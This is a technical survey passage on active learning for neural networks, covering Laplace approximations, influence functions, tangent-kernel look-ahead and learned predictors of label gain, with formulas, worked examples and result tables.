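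Other researchers have had less success with the Laplace approximation. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) compares ways of estimating uncertainty while adapting multi-modal language models. It starts with ten labelled examples and uses BALD to choose more. Every Bayesian method except Laplace improved the log loss, which the paper tentatively attributes to a poor estimate of the Hessian from so few examples. This can happen because, in the formula for a last layer, ten examples add curvature in at most ten directions. With 384 features, the prior alone determines the curvature in the other 374.

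The approximation can also be slow to fit. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), fitting it to the last layer of a robot-control model with 550 million weights took about five hours per round, even with a simplified Hessian. Training a second model took less time and gave much better calibrated uncertainty scores.

### Counting labels in feature space

With fixed features, a program can also run probabilistic active learning in the way Kottke and colleagues suggested, by counting similar labelled examples in feature space. A common measure of the similarity between two feature vectors is

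$$K(h, h') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h-h' \rVert^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

The total similarity to each class's labelled examples takes the place of the label statistics in the PAL and xPAL formulas.

The width $s$ determines how many labels count as nearby. Suppose a photograph is at squared distances of 0.2 and 1 from two labelled cats and 6 from a labelled dog. With $2s^2 = 1$, the program counts 1.2 labels, almost all for cats. With $2s^2 = 4$, it counts 2.0 labels, of which 11% are for dogs. The larger width makes the photograph seem both better covered and more ambiguous.

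Kottke and colleagues set the width from the number of features and examples, but a rule that suits a few features may fail for hundreds. For 200 examples with two independent, normally distributed features, about 6% of pairs would have a similarity above 0.37. With 384 such features, almost no pair would exceed 0.00001, because distances between random points become nearly equal as features are added. The program would treat every example as isolated. Learned features are not independent, and images of the same class tend to cluster, so more pairs should be similar in practice. But someone would still have to choose the width again, with few labels to check it against.

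No published study appears to have tested PAL or xPAL on a deep network's features yet. Kottke helped develop the scikit-activeml library (Herde, Pham and colleagues, 2026). Yet the library's tutorial on DINOv2 features compares ten other strategies but not PAL, xPAL or expected error reduction.

*Active Learning Guided by Efficient Surrogate Learners* (An, Park and Kim, 2023) takes a closely related approach, pairing the network with a Gaussian process that learns from each new label between full retrainings of the network. The Gaussian process treats two images as similar only if both the images and the network's predictions for them are similar. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, including the predictions reduced the average gap between the Gaussian process and the network by 34%. The method chooses the example with the largest expected information gain over the whole dataset.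 It matched or beat leading strategies on four datasets, which suggests that a similarity-based model can guide a deep network, though the paper doesn't test PAL's score.

*Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (2024) combines a Laplace approximation with EPIG. The method treats only the image projection layer as uncertain, and updates that layer and its covariance after each new example instead of refitting them.

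### When fixed features are good enough

Fixed features are much easier to justify when they come from a large pretrained model, because they don't depend on the few labels collected so far. DINOv2 learned its features from unlabelled images before active learning began, so the program can compute them once and reuse them in every round. In the BoSS experiments, a last layer on DINOv2 features averaged 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with roughly 80 to 150 randomly chosen labels. Mussmann and colleagues' networks averaged 81% with random selection, after starting with 5,000 labels. *To Label or Not to Label* (2025) also reported faster learning on CIFAR-10 with features from SimCLR, another network trained without labels.

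The approximation fails when the features lack something the task requires. Suppose they capture the shape of a garment but not its fabric, and the task is to separate cotton shirts from silk ones. The two kinds of shirt have the same features, so no last layer can distinguish them. As labels arrive, the predicted probability settles near 0.5 and its variance shrinks. Expected error reduction would then assign no value to more shirt labels, although retraining the earlier layers on those labels might produce features that capture fabric. Cohn and colleagues' method had the same limitation because it ignored bias.

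Classes with no labeled examples cause a different error. In the BoSS experiments, the flower dataset had 102 classes but only 25 starting labels, so at least 77 classes had no example. A look-ahead score weights each possible label by the network's current probability for it, which is unreliable for a class the network hasn't been trained on. If the class is missing from the program's list of classes, its weight is zero, and the score leaves out the benefit of discovering it.

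Distribution shift is dangerous when the network gives a new kind of image almost the same features as a familiar one. The variance is then low, so the score gives no reason to request a label, even if the prediction is wrong. If the new image's features instead point in a direction with few labels, the variance is high and the score can reflect the uncertainty.

One compromise is to fix the features only while choosing a batch, then retrain the whole network and recompute the features and covariance. This limits how long an error can last, but each score still leaves out any benefit from changing the features. Including that benefit requires estimating how a label would affect the earlier layers too, for example by treating the whole network as approximately linear in its weights.

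## Estimating the effect of retraining from gradients

Several methods use gradients to estimate how training on a new label would change all of a network's layers. The gradient of the loss on one example shows how a small change to each weight would alter that loss, and computing it takes only a few times as long as making a prediction. Training follows such gradients step by step, so the gradients at the current weights give an estimate of where further training would lead.

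These methods differ in how much of the retraining they approximate. The simplest takes a single gradient step on the new label. Influence functions estimate the weights the network would reach if it were trained on the new label together with the old ones. The tangent-kernel method replaces the network with a linear model and computes the result of training that model to completion.

### One gradient step

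Expected model output change, which dates from 2014, selects the example whose label would change the model's predictions most. Its inventors used it with Gaussian processes, which have an exact update. Käding, Rodner and colleagues (2016), in *Active and Continuous Exploration with Deep Neural Networks*, adapted it to deep networks. Let $\theta$ be the current weights, $\theta^+$ the weights after training with candidate $x$ labelled $y$, and $f(x';\theta)$ the network's outputs for an evaluation example $x'$. The score is

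$$\Delta(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\; \mathbb{E}_{x'} \left\lVert f(x';\theta^+) - f(x';\theta) \right\rVert_1.$$

To avoid retraining, Käding and colleagues assume that the network takes one gradient step of size $\gamma$ on the new example alone. Write $g(x,y)$ for the gradient of the loss on that example. The change in the outputs is then approximately

$$\gamma \left\lVert \nabla_\theta f(x';\theta)^\top g(x,y) \right\rVert_1.$$

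The change is large when the weights that the new label would move most are also the weights that matter most for $x'$.

Suppose a two-class network gives a candidate post a 0.7 probability of being about baseball, and the dot product of the post's last-layer features with those of an evaluation post is 0.8. If the annotator answers "baseball", one gradient step on the last layer raises the evaluation post's log odds by $\gamma$ × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24$\gamma$. If the answer is "hockey", the log odds fall by $\gamma$ × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56$\gamma$. The expected size of the change is 0.336$\gamma$. Käding and colleagues save time by considering only the most likely label, which gives 0.24$\gamma$.

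Käding and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The network started with 100 images from each of ten classes, and the pool added ten new classes. At each step, the program compared 1,000 random groups of 25 images and requested labels for the best group. Averaged over nine runs, the method was more accurate at almost every step than random selection and three scores based on the network's confidence. But every group contained images of only one class, so the program had to use the true labels to form the groups. They describe the test as a proof of concept.

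Mohamadi and colleagues later found that a one-step version did not beat random selection on handwritten digits. A single step ignores the existing labels, so fitting the weights to a new image may worsen the predictions for old ones. Actual retraining would then move the weights partly back.

### Where the weights would settle

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to find observations that strongly affect a fitted model. The method gives an example a tiny weight in the training loss and calculates how the best-fitting parameters shift.

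Let the trained weights $\theta$ minimise $L(\theta)$, the average loss on $n$ labelled examples. Now add the candidate's loss with weight $\epsilon$. At the new minimum $\theta_\epsilon$, the total gradient is zero:

$$\nabla L(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\, g(x,y) = 0,$$

where the candidate's gradient $g$ is also taken at $\theta_\epsilon$. Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$ gives

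$$H\, \frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + g(x,y) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} g(x,y),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of $L$. Adding one ordinary example corresponds to $\epsilon = 1/n$. By the chain rule, the loss $R$ on the evaluation set changes by approximately

$$\Delta R(x,y) \approx -\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla R^\top H^{-1} g(x,y).$$

The inverse Hessian gives more weight to directions that the existing labels leave uncertain. Suppose a model has two weights, with a curvature of 1 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second, and the evaluation loss has a gradient of (0.3, 0.3). One candidate has a gradient of (0.5, 0) and another has (0, 0.2). Their plain dot products with the evaluation gradient are 0.15 and 0.06, so the first candidate ranks higher. With the inverse Hessian, the products are 0.15 and 0.6, so the second candidate is four times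 as valuable. With 100 labelled examples, adding the second candidate should lower the evaluation loss by about 0.006.

For a last layer with fixed features, the influence formula is nearly the same as the Laplace update. It lacks only the factor $1 + av$, which accounts for the curvature that the new example adds. In the earlier case with two evenly split labels, the influence formula raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.583, while the Laplace update raises it to 0.571.

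### Avoiding the inverse

The full Hessian of a deep network is too large to store or invert, but the program needs only the vector $s = H^{-1}\nabla R$, which is the same for every candidate. After computing $s$ once, the program scores each candidate with one gradient and one dot product.

Software can multiply a Hessian by a vector without building the matrix, in time proportional to the number of weights. One way to find $s$ is the conjugate gradient method, which solves $Hs = \nabla R$ through a series of such products. Another, LiSSA, starts from $s_0 = \nabla R$ and repeats

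$$s_j = \nabla R + (I - H)\, s_{j-1}.$$

If the sequence converges, $s$ stops changing, so $Hs = \nabla R$. With a single weight, a curvature of 0.5 and a gradient of 1, the values are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, which approach the correct answer of 2. LiSSA estimates the Hessian at each step from a few random training examples, so it is quick but noisy.

Stopping the iteration early underestimates how far the weights move in flat directions. After 250 steps, the estimate reaches 92% of its correct value in a direction with a curvature of 0.01, but only 22% where the curvature is 0.001. Flat directions can also leave the Hessian without an inverse. The usual remedy, called damping, adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction, which limits how far the estimated weights can move.

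### Averages that cancel

The formula requires the candidate's label, which is unknown. Expected error reduction therefore averages the formula's result over the possible labels, weighted by the network's own probabilities. With influence functions, that average is always zero.

The example of the two posts shows why. An answer of "baseball" would raise the evaluation post's log odds by 0.24$\gamma$ with probability 0.7, and "hockey" would lower them by 0.56$\gamma$ with probability 0.3. The average change is 0.168$\gamma$ − 0.168$\gamma$ = 0. In general, under log loss,

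$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\, g(x,y) = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x) = -\nabla \sum_y p(y \mid x) = -\nabla 1 = 0.$$

Because the influence formula is linear in $g$, the expected change is zero for every candidate and every evaluation loss. Exact look-ahead avoids this problem because entropy is a curved function of the probability. In the earlier example with two sampled models, the evaluation post's probability moved equally far up or down, but its entropy fell either way. A linear approximation leaves out the curvature and therefore misses the whole gain. Expected model output change avoids the cancellation by taking the size of each change before averaging.

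Liu, Ding and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem in *Influence Selection for Active Learning*. On CIFAR-10, they averaged the gradients over the network's top one, two, five or all ten classes. With 5,000 labels, accuracy was 81.2% using only the top class and 72.3% using all ten, compared with 77.8% for random selection. They explain that the gradients for the two most likely classes can point in opposite directions and partly cancel. With all ten classes, the gradients cancel completely, so the scores should have been only rounding error.

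Their method, ISAL, therefore treats the most likely class as the true label. This gives a nonzero score, but it assumes the annotator will agree with the network. An image that the network confidently misclassifies has a small gradient under its predicted label, so it gets a low score even though its true label might be very useful.

### Influence selection on images

ISAL chooses the candidates that it estimates will most reduce the loss on a labelled reference set, whereas expected error reduction estimates the remaining error from the classifier's own probabilities. ISAL computes $s$ by averaging four LiSSA estimates of 250 steps each, then makes one pass through the pool.

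Liu and colleagues tested ISAL by training ResNet-18, a common image network, on 1,000 to 10,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, adding 1,000 at a time. ISAL reached K-Centers' final accuracy with 12% fewer labels, and random selection's with 23% fewer. On CIFAR-100 the savings were 2.9% and 9.3%. ISAL did badly at first, reaching 54.9% accuracy with 2,000 CIFAR-10 labels, while random selection reached 58.4%.

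These savings are probably overstated, because the classification experiments used the test set as the reference set, so the labels used to measure each network's accuracy had also helped to choose its training images. Liu and colleagues also tried using labelled training images as the reference set, which gives a fairer comparison. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at several stages.

| Selection method | 3,000 labels | 5,000 labels | 7,000 labels | 9,000 labels |
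|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISAL, test images as reference | 67.7% | 81.2% | 86.0% | 89.3% |
| ISAL, first 1,000 labelled images | 67.1% | 80.6% | 85.7% | 88.9% |
| ISAL, all labelled images so far | 67.1% | 80.1% | 84.9% | 88.7% |
| K-Centers | 67.7% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 88.6% |
| Random selection | 67.6% | 77.8% | 83.1% | 86.5% |

Without the test labels, ISAL still clearly beat random selection from 5,000 labels onwards, but its lead over K-Centers at 9,000 labels fell from 0.7 percentage points to 0.3 or less. Training images make a poor reference set because training has already minimised the network's loss on them. If it reached an exact minimum with no penalty on large weights, the average gradient over these images would be zero, and so would every score.

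Leaving out the inverse Hessian made little difference. With 9,000 labels, the product of gradients alone reached 88.6%, against 89.3% for the full method. That product estimates the effect of a single gradient step on the reference loss, so most of ISAL's advantage over random selection doesn't depend on estimating where the weights would converge.

Liu and colleagues also applied ISAL to object detection, where annotators draw a box around each object. They counted boxes instead of images because some images contain dozens of objects. On COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, ISAL reached the target accuracy with 16% fewer boxes than random selection, while the other strategies needed more boxes than random selection. These experiments also used the evaluation images as the reference set.

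*Salutary Labeling with Zero Human Annotation* (2024) handles the missing label differently. Its program automatically labels the examples it selects, so nobody has to label them by hand.

### A second opinion on the label

Another way to avoid the cancellation is to take the label probabilities from a different model. Yao, Dumitrascu and colleagues do this in their method GOIMDA, described in *Goal-Oriented Influence-Maximizing Data Acquisition for Learning and Optimization* (February 2026). They trace the use of influence functions for active learning to a 2019 paper by Minjie Xu and Gary Kazantsev, which relied on the current model's own predictions.

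GOIMDA lets the user specify a goal $G$ that depends on the network's weights, such as the loss on a set of unlabelled target examples. The program chooses the candidate with the largest value of

$$\nabla G^\top H^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[ g(x,y) \right],$$

where $q$ comes from an ensemble of five or ten networks. Each starts from different weights and trains on a different subset of the labelled data. The ensemble also supplies the unknown labels of the target examples.

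For a two-class last layer, with network probabilities $p$, ensemble probabilities $q$ and feature vectors $h$, the score becomes

$$\sum_{x'} \big(p(x') - q(x')\big)\; h'^\top H^{-1} h\; \big(p(x) - q(x)\big).$$

A candidate scores well if the network and the ensemble disagree about it, and if correcting that disagreement would also bring the network closer to the ensemble on the targets. Suppose the network gives a target post a 0.8 probability of being about baseball and the ensemble gives it 0.6. For a candidate post, the network gives 0.7 and the ensemble 0.4. If $h'^\top H^{-1}h$ is 2, the target adds (0.8 − 0.6) × 2 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.12 to the candidate's score.

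If the ensemble's average for the candidate were also 0.7, the score would be zero, even if half the ensemble's networks gave 0.95 and the other half 0.45. BALD would give the candidate a high score because of that split. GOIMDA therefore detects errors in the network's average prediction, and can miss labels that are useful because they would settle a disagreement among plausible models.

Yao and colleagues also give a shorter formula that drops the factor $p(x') - q(x')$ because it is the same for every candidate. Dropping it works only when there is a single target and the difference is positive, because a negative difference would reverse the ranking and several targets need separate weights.

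They tested the value of the disagreement term with logistic regression on artificial data, where they knew the true parameters. Over 200 runs, using the true error in the parameters gave the fastest learning, and an estimate from resampled data came close. Replacing the error with a vector of ones slowed learning but still did better than random selection.

The neural network tests used small networks with two hidden layers. Each run started with 20 labelled handwritten digits and added one label at a time. The table gives the median number of labels needed over four runs.

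| Accuracy reached | GOIMDA | BALD | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 108 | 109 | 150 |
| 90% | 422 | 445 | 901 |
| 95% | 1,150 | 1,589 | 4,522 |

The saving over BALD is substantial only at 95%. GOIMDA also did best on handwritten letters and matched or slightly exceeded BALD on film reviews. But BALD's networks had extra dropout layers, so part of the difference may come from the networks rather than the choice of examples. Yao and colleagues did not compare GOIMDA with margin sampling, BADGE or a look-ahead method such as EPIG in these tests.

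The program updates the main network and the ensemble after every label, so reaching 95% on the digits with an ensemble of ten took about 12,000 network updates. Exact look-ahead over the same pool would need hundreds of millions of trainings, but even 12,000 updates would be too many for most projects with large networks. Choosing the top-scoring examples as a batch would reduce the number of updates but could select near-duplicates. Yao and colleagues leave a better batch method to future work.

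The same formula can guide a search for the best design, with the goal defined as the true value of the design that the model currently recommends. On three standard test functions with noisy measurements, GOIMDA generally found good solutions in fewer evaluations than five methods based on Gaussian processes.

### How accurate influence estimates are

Influence estimates work well for simple models. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) removed images of handwritten digits from the training data of a logistic regression model, retrained it, and found that the estimates closely matched the actual changes in loss. LiSSA was also accurate with ten repeats of 5,000 steps.

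Results for deep networks are much less consistent. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared the estimated effects of removing individual training images with the actual effects of removing them and training further. For each test image, they used the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence. The table gives the rank correlations between estimated and actual effects for networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical.

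| Images | Network | Test image with the highest loss | Test image with a median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Small network, 2,600 weights | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Handwritten digits | LeNet, 44,000 weights | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Handwritten digits | ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Handwritten digits | ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
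| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Accuracy generally fell as networks grew deeper. Weight decay helped in some cases, raising the correlation from 0.51 to 0.97 for a tiny network that classified iris flowers. But for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the correlation for the highest-loss image was higher without weight decay, at 0.69. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) also used the iris data and found no statistically significant difference between the correlations for the model types it compared.

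On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. However, the comparison was unreliable because, as with exact look-ahead, the effect of a single example was hard to separate from the effects of training. When Basu and colleagues trained the network for two more passes without removing any examples, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68.

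The estimates may also measure something different from the effect of retraining. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) separated the causes of the mismatch. Influence functions describe small changes from the current weights, whereas retraining often starts from scratch. Damping keeps the estimated weights close to the old ones. The formula also assumes that training had reached a minimum, but researchers usually stop earlier, so some of the change after removing an example comes from training for longer. These three differences caused most of the mismatch. The errors from the straight-line approximation and from estimating $H^{-1}$ were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

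Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the effect of removing an example while keeping the network's other predictions close to what they were. That estimate is useful for finding mislabelled data. People doing active learning, however, usually want to know the effect of training a network from scratch on the enlarged dataset. It is unclear how much this difference matters, because Basu and colleagues found similar correlations whether they retrained from scratch or continued from the old weights.

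All these tests removed examples that the network had already learned. A new example usually has a larger gradient, so the approximation has to cover a larger change in the weights. But a query strategy adds up the estimated effects on many evaluation examples, so some of the errors for individual images may cancel out.

### Training a linear copy of the network

Mohamadi and colleagues imitate more of the training. They replace the trained network with a linear approximation around its current weights $\theta_0$:

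$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top (\theta - \theta_0).$$

The approximation is a linear model with one feature for every weight in the network. Under squared-error loss, it has an exact formula for the result of training to completion. The formula needs only the dot products between the gradients of pairs of examples,

$$\Theta(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top\, \nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0),$$

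which form the empirical neural tangent kernel. Two examples have a large kernel value if changing the weights to raise the output for one would also raise it for the other. With 1,000 labelled images, the program has to invert a matrix with 1,000 rows and columns, however many weights the network has.

Adding a candidate adds one row and one column to this matrix. The program can update the predictions without inverting the larger matrix. Let $X$ be the labelled inputs, $Y$ their labels and $f(x)$ the current network's output. Define

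$$v = \Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\Theta(X,x), \qquad u = \Theta(x,x) - \Theta(x,X)\,v.$$

If the candidate $x$ receives label $y$, the prediction for an evaluation example becomes

$$f^+(x') = f^{\text{lin}}(x') + \frac{\Theta(x',x) - \Theta(x',X)\,v}{u}\, \Big( y - f(x) - v^\top\big(Y - f(X)\big) \Big),$$

where $f^{\text{lin}}$ is the linear model trained on the existing labels. The paper prints $v$ without the inverse, but the formula is correct only with it.

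The expression in large brackets is the difference between the new label and the linear model's current prediction for the candidate. The fraction determines how much of that difference carries over to $x'$. Its numerator measures how much $x'$ and the candidate have in common after accounting for the labelled examples, and $u$ is the part of the candidate that those examples don't explain. In a Gaussian process with the same kernel, these quantities are the covariance and variance from the earlier update formula.

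Suppose the network perfectly fits its only labelled image, and each image has a kernel value of 1 with itself. The candidate has a kernel value of 0.6 with the labelled image and 0.8 with the evaluation image, and the labelled and evaluation images have a kernel value of 0.5 with each other. Then $v$ = 0.6, $u$ = 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, and the fraction is (0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6)/0.64 = 0.78. If the network's output for "cat" is 0.6 on the candidate and the annotator confirms that label, the target is 1 and the output for the evaluation image rises by 0.78 × 0.4 = 0.31.

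At the candidate, the fraction equals 1, so the linear model fits the new label exactly. A single gradient step would instead depend on an arbitrary step size and would not account for the labelled image.

Mohamadi and colleagues simplify the calculation further by using the gradients of only one of the network's outputs and applying the resulting kernel to every class. This reduces the time and memory the kernel requires by a factor of about the number of classes squared. They use the kernel of the trained network because the theoretical kernel for infinitely wide networks describes practical networks poorly.

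### Change in outputs, not error

The method could supply the retrained predictions for expected error reduction, but Mohamadi and colleagues use a different score in their main experiments. It adds up how much the outputs would change if the candidate received its most likely label $\hat y$:

$$\mathrm{MLMOC}(x) = \sum_{x' \in U} \left\lVert f(x') - f^+(x') \right\rVert_2.$$

MLMOC stands for "most likely model output change". It measures change in the network's outputs, whether that change makes the predictions better or worse.

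They chose output change partly because it worked better in early trials, for which they report no figures. They also argue that the expected error consists largely of uncertainty that no label can remove, so small errors in estimating the total could hide the effect of one label. If the remaining entropy is 2,000 nats and the best candidate would reduce it by 1, an error of 0.1% in the total is twice the gain. The irreducible part is the same for every candidate and would cancel in a comparison if the estimates were exact, so the strength of this argument depends on how much the errors vary between candidates.

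Using only the most likely label reduces the computation by a factor equal to the number of classes, and it did not lower accuracy in tests by Mohamadi and colleagues. They also suspect that a fairly accurate network's top prediction is more reliable than the small probabilities it gives other classes, particularly when the network trains with squared error.

If the network already fits its labelled examples, the score is the distance between $\hat y$ and the current output multiplied by the total effect that a change at $x$ would have on the pool. The distance is large when the network is unsure. Probabilistic active learning similarly multiplies gain by density, but it also uses a count of labels to judge whether more labels would reduce the uncertainty. This score has no such count, so an image that is ambiguous even to people can still score highly.

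### Speed and accuracy

Let $L$ be the number of labelled examples, $U$ the size of the pool, $P$ the number of weights and $E$ the number of passes in a training run. Ordinary retraining, with one label tried per candidate, takes time proportional to $LUPE$. Mohamadi and colleagues give $LUP$ for their method when the pool is larger than the labelled set, which saves a factor of $E$. Their estimate omits the time needed to compute kernel values between candidates and evaluation examples. If the pool serves as both, there are $U^2$ of these values, and computing them can take longer than the rest of the method.

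Updating from a stored inverse is enough by itself to save a lot of computation. With 1,000 labelled images and 6,000 candidates, inverting a matrix for every candidate would take roughly 6 trillion operations. Inverting one matrix and reusing it takes about 1 billion, plus about 6 billion to compute $v$ for all the candidates.

In the earlier comparison, the tangent-kernel method was over 100 times as fast as retraining on handwritten digits and gave more accurate classifiers, but the retraining used only 15 passes per candidate. The comparison therefore shows that the method beats a rough version of retraining, but not how closely it matches a thorough one.

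Mohamadi and colleagues computed the same output-change score on the digits with other approximations. The single gradient step, the Gaussian process classifier and the infinite-width kernel all failed to beat random selection, and only the trained network's kernel beat it. This advantage held for networks of various widths, although the theory is exact only for infinitely wide ones.

The main experiments compared the method with random selection, entropy, margin sampling, BADGE and a network trained to predict losses. In each round, the methods selected 1,000 examples to label from a random subset of 6,000 candidates, and the researchers repeated every experiment with six random seeds. On SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, the tangent-kernel method was more accurate than all the others throughout. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it matched or beat the best of them. These results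 support choosing examples by predicting changes in a network's outputs, but they don't test whether estimating its future error would work as well.

The linear model can also learn from a true label without retraining the network. In another test on the digits, the program added each true label to the kernel before choosing the next image. Accuracy passed 94% after one round and reached 96% by the third, higher than when the program chose each batch without seeing the labels. This method suits projects in which annotators label examples faster than the network can train.

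The method is still slower than entropy sampling and BADGE. Entropy sampling makes one pass through the pool, which takes time proportional to $UP$. Computing the kernel between the pool and 10,000 labelled images, the starting number for CIFAR-100, takes about 10,000 times as much work by the same count. Faster solvers reduce the time to about $L\sqrt{L}\,P$ when the labelled set is the larger one, but the time still grows faster than the number of labels.

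## Learning to predict the gain from a label

The tangent-kernel method still has to compute each candidate's effect between rounds of labelling. A program could do most of that work in advance. One way is to measure how much individual labels improved a classifier on earlier tasks and train a second model to predict the improvement. Another is to use a network that takes the labelled examples as input, so that a program can test a possible label by changing the input instead of retraining the network.

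### A regressor trained on measured gains

Konyushkova, Sznitman and Fua (2017), in *Learning Active Learning from Data*, begin with a case where uncertainty sampling goes wrong. They drew two overlapping clouds of points, one per class, trained a logistic regression on one point from each, and measured how much each further label lowered the test error. The most useful points had a predicted probability near 0.5 when the classes were equal in size, but the best probability moved away from 0.5 when one class had twice as many points as the other. Outliers, label noise and the shape of the data can shift it further. Nobody has a formula for all these effects together, so Konyushkova and colleagues fit a model to them.

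Their program starts with a dataset whose labels it already has. It trains a classifier on a few random examples and measures the loss on a test set. Then it adds one more random example with its true label, retrains, and records the fall in test loss. If the error drops from 12% to 11.5%, the recorded gain is 0.5 percentage points. The program repeats this for many starting sets of different sizes, and fits a regressor $g$ that predicts the gain from a description $\phi$ of the classifier and a description $\psi_x$ of the candidate. On a new task, it asks for the label of

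$$x^* = \arg\max_x\; g(\phi, \psi_x).$$

The regressor's input doesn't include the candidate's label, so its prediction is an average over the labels that similar candidates had. The prediction therefore estimates the true gain that Evans and colleagues called model retraining improvement. The regressor relies on real labels, though from a different task, whereas expected error reduction relies on the current classifier's probabilities. Averaging over many retrainings also removes much of the noise in any single one.

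In most of the experiments, both the classifier and the regressor were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The regressor had seven inputs:

- the predicted probability of the first class for the candidate
- the share of that class among the labelled examples
- the forest's accuracy, estimated from labelled examples that individual trees had not trained on
- the variance of the importance that the forest gives to different features
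- the variance of the trees' predictions on unlabelled examples
- the average depth of the trees
- the number of labelled examples.

Of these, only the predicted probability and the variance of the trees' predictions can differ between candidates in the same round. None of them measures how many other examples resemble the candidate, so an isolated post in Portuguese would get the same score as a typical post with the same two values. Konyushkova and colleagues mention distances to other examples as possible inputs, but this version doesn't use them.

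The random starting sets create another mismatch, because after a few rounds of active learning the labelled examples are no longer random. An iterative version first learns to choose a third example to add to two random ones, then uses that rule to build the sets from which it learns to choose the fourth, and so on.

Konyushkova and colleagues trained both versions on artificial two-dimensional data and applied them unchanged to three real datasets: microscope images of rat brain tissue, brain scans with tumours, and credit card transactions, of which only 0.17% were fraudulent. Both beat uncertainty sampling on all three, and the iterative version did best. They also trained one regressor on 100 labelled DNA sequences and another on 200 simulated particle collisions, then used each to choose more examples to label for the same dataset. These specialised regressors also beat the alternatives,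 which included random selection, uncertainty sampling and, for the DNA sequences, a method that learns to switch between existing strategies.

Collecting the measured gains took about 1.9 hours for the DNA data and 2.7 hours for the collisions, but was done only once. Choosing an example from 22,934 brain-scan candidates took 0.88 seconds, compared with 0.12 seconds for uncertainty sampling. Exact expected error reduction would have had to train about 46,000 forests to make the same choice. The experiments did not include expected error reduction, so they don't show that the learned predictions are more accurate than that method's estimates.

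### Transfer between tasks

Surprisingly, a rule learned from two-dimensional clouds of points works on brain scans with 188 features. Its seven inputs probably explain much of this, since a predicted probability or a tree depth means roughly the same thing on any dataset. But such general inputs also limit what the rule can learn about a particular task.

Chang, Vembu and colleagues (2019), in *Using Error Decay Prediction to Overcome Practical Issues of Deep Active Learning*, object that nobody knows which pairs of datasets such a predictor will transfer between. They add that more complex predictors usually need a lot of training data from a similar task, such as the same kind of text in another language. A project that has such data may have less need for active learning.

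Their own method, which Andrew McCallum of the 2001 paper helped develop, learns only from the current task. It divides words and sentences into clusters and fits a curve to how the error in each cluster changes as labels are added. It then chooses the next batch from the clusters where the curves predict the largest total fall in error. If the labels in a cluster are inherently noisy, its error stays high but its curve is flat, so the method requests few labels there, whereas uncertainty sampling would keep choosing examples from it.

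To fit a curve from so few observations, Chang and colleagues assume that the error in a cluster depends only on the number of labels in that cluster. Probabilistic active learning makes much the same assumption about neighbourhoods. Chang and colleagues tested their method on finding names in text, where neighbouring words clearly affect one another. When the program had access to a model's final answers but not its probabilities, the method beat strategies that seek only variety. When probabilities were available and the labels were clean, uncertainty sampling generally saved more labels than their method.

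### Imitating a one-step oracle

Bakker, van Hoof and Welling (2023), in *Learning Objective-Specific Active Learning Strategies with Attentive Neural Processes*, also learn from the current task, but measure gains by retraining. They first built the myopic oracle, a strategy to imitate. For each candidate, the oracle adds the true label, retrains the classifier and measures the change in test accuracy. It then chooses the candidate with the largest improvement. A real project could not use the oracle because it needs every label in advance.

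To imitate the oracle, the program splits the labelled examples 300 times into a simulated labelled set, containing between 10% and 90% of them, and a simulated pool. Because the program has the labels for the simulated pool, it can apply the oracle's procedure there, using 100 separate labelled examples in place of the test set. It then trains a neural process on the measured gains and uses it to predict gains in the real pool.

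A neural process is a network that takes a set of examples as context and predicts an output for each new input. Bakker and colleagues chose it because the order of the labelled examples shouldn't affect the scores, and because a one-step score for one candidate shouldn't depend on the other candidates. An attention mechanism lets the prediction for each candidate depend most on the relevant labelled examples. The network takes raw features as input, so it doesn't need hand-designed summaries like the seven Konyushkova and colleagues used. But Bakker and colleagues gave the network only the features of the labelled examples, not their classes.

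They tested it with logistic regression, starting from 100 labels and adding ten, one at a time. In the imbalanced tests, they cut one class to a tenth of its usual number of examples and used an accuracy measure that weighted both classes equally. They also trained some classifiers with extra weight on the rare class. The table shows the average final accuracy over nine runs on two datasets, one of mushrooms and one of census records.

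| Dataset and setting | Oracle | Neural process | Uncertainty sampling | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, balanced | 93% | 88% | 90% | 89% |
| Mushrooms, imbalanced | 83% | 67% | 66% | 59% |
| Mushrooms, imbalanced, weighted training | 93% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Census, balanced | 82% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Census, imbalanced | 68% | 64% | 66% | 63% |
| Census, imbalanced, weighted training | 72% | 69% | 69% | 67% |

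The neural process clearly beat random selection only on the imbalanced mushroom data, where uncertainty sampling did about as well. On a third dataset, waveforms, it had the best average accuracy of the practical strategies in the balanced setting and the second best with weighted training. It did worse with support vector machines, so the results depend on the classifier as well as the data.

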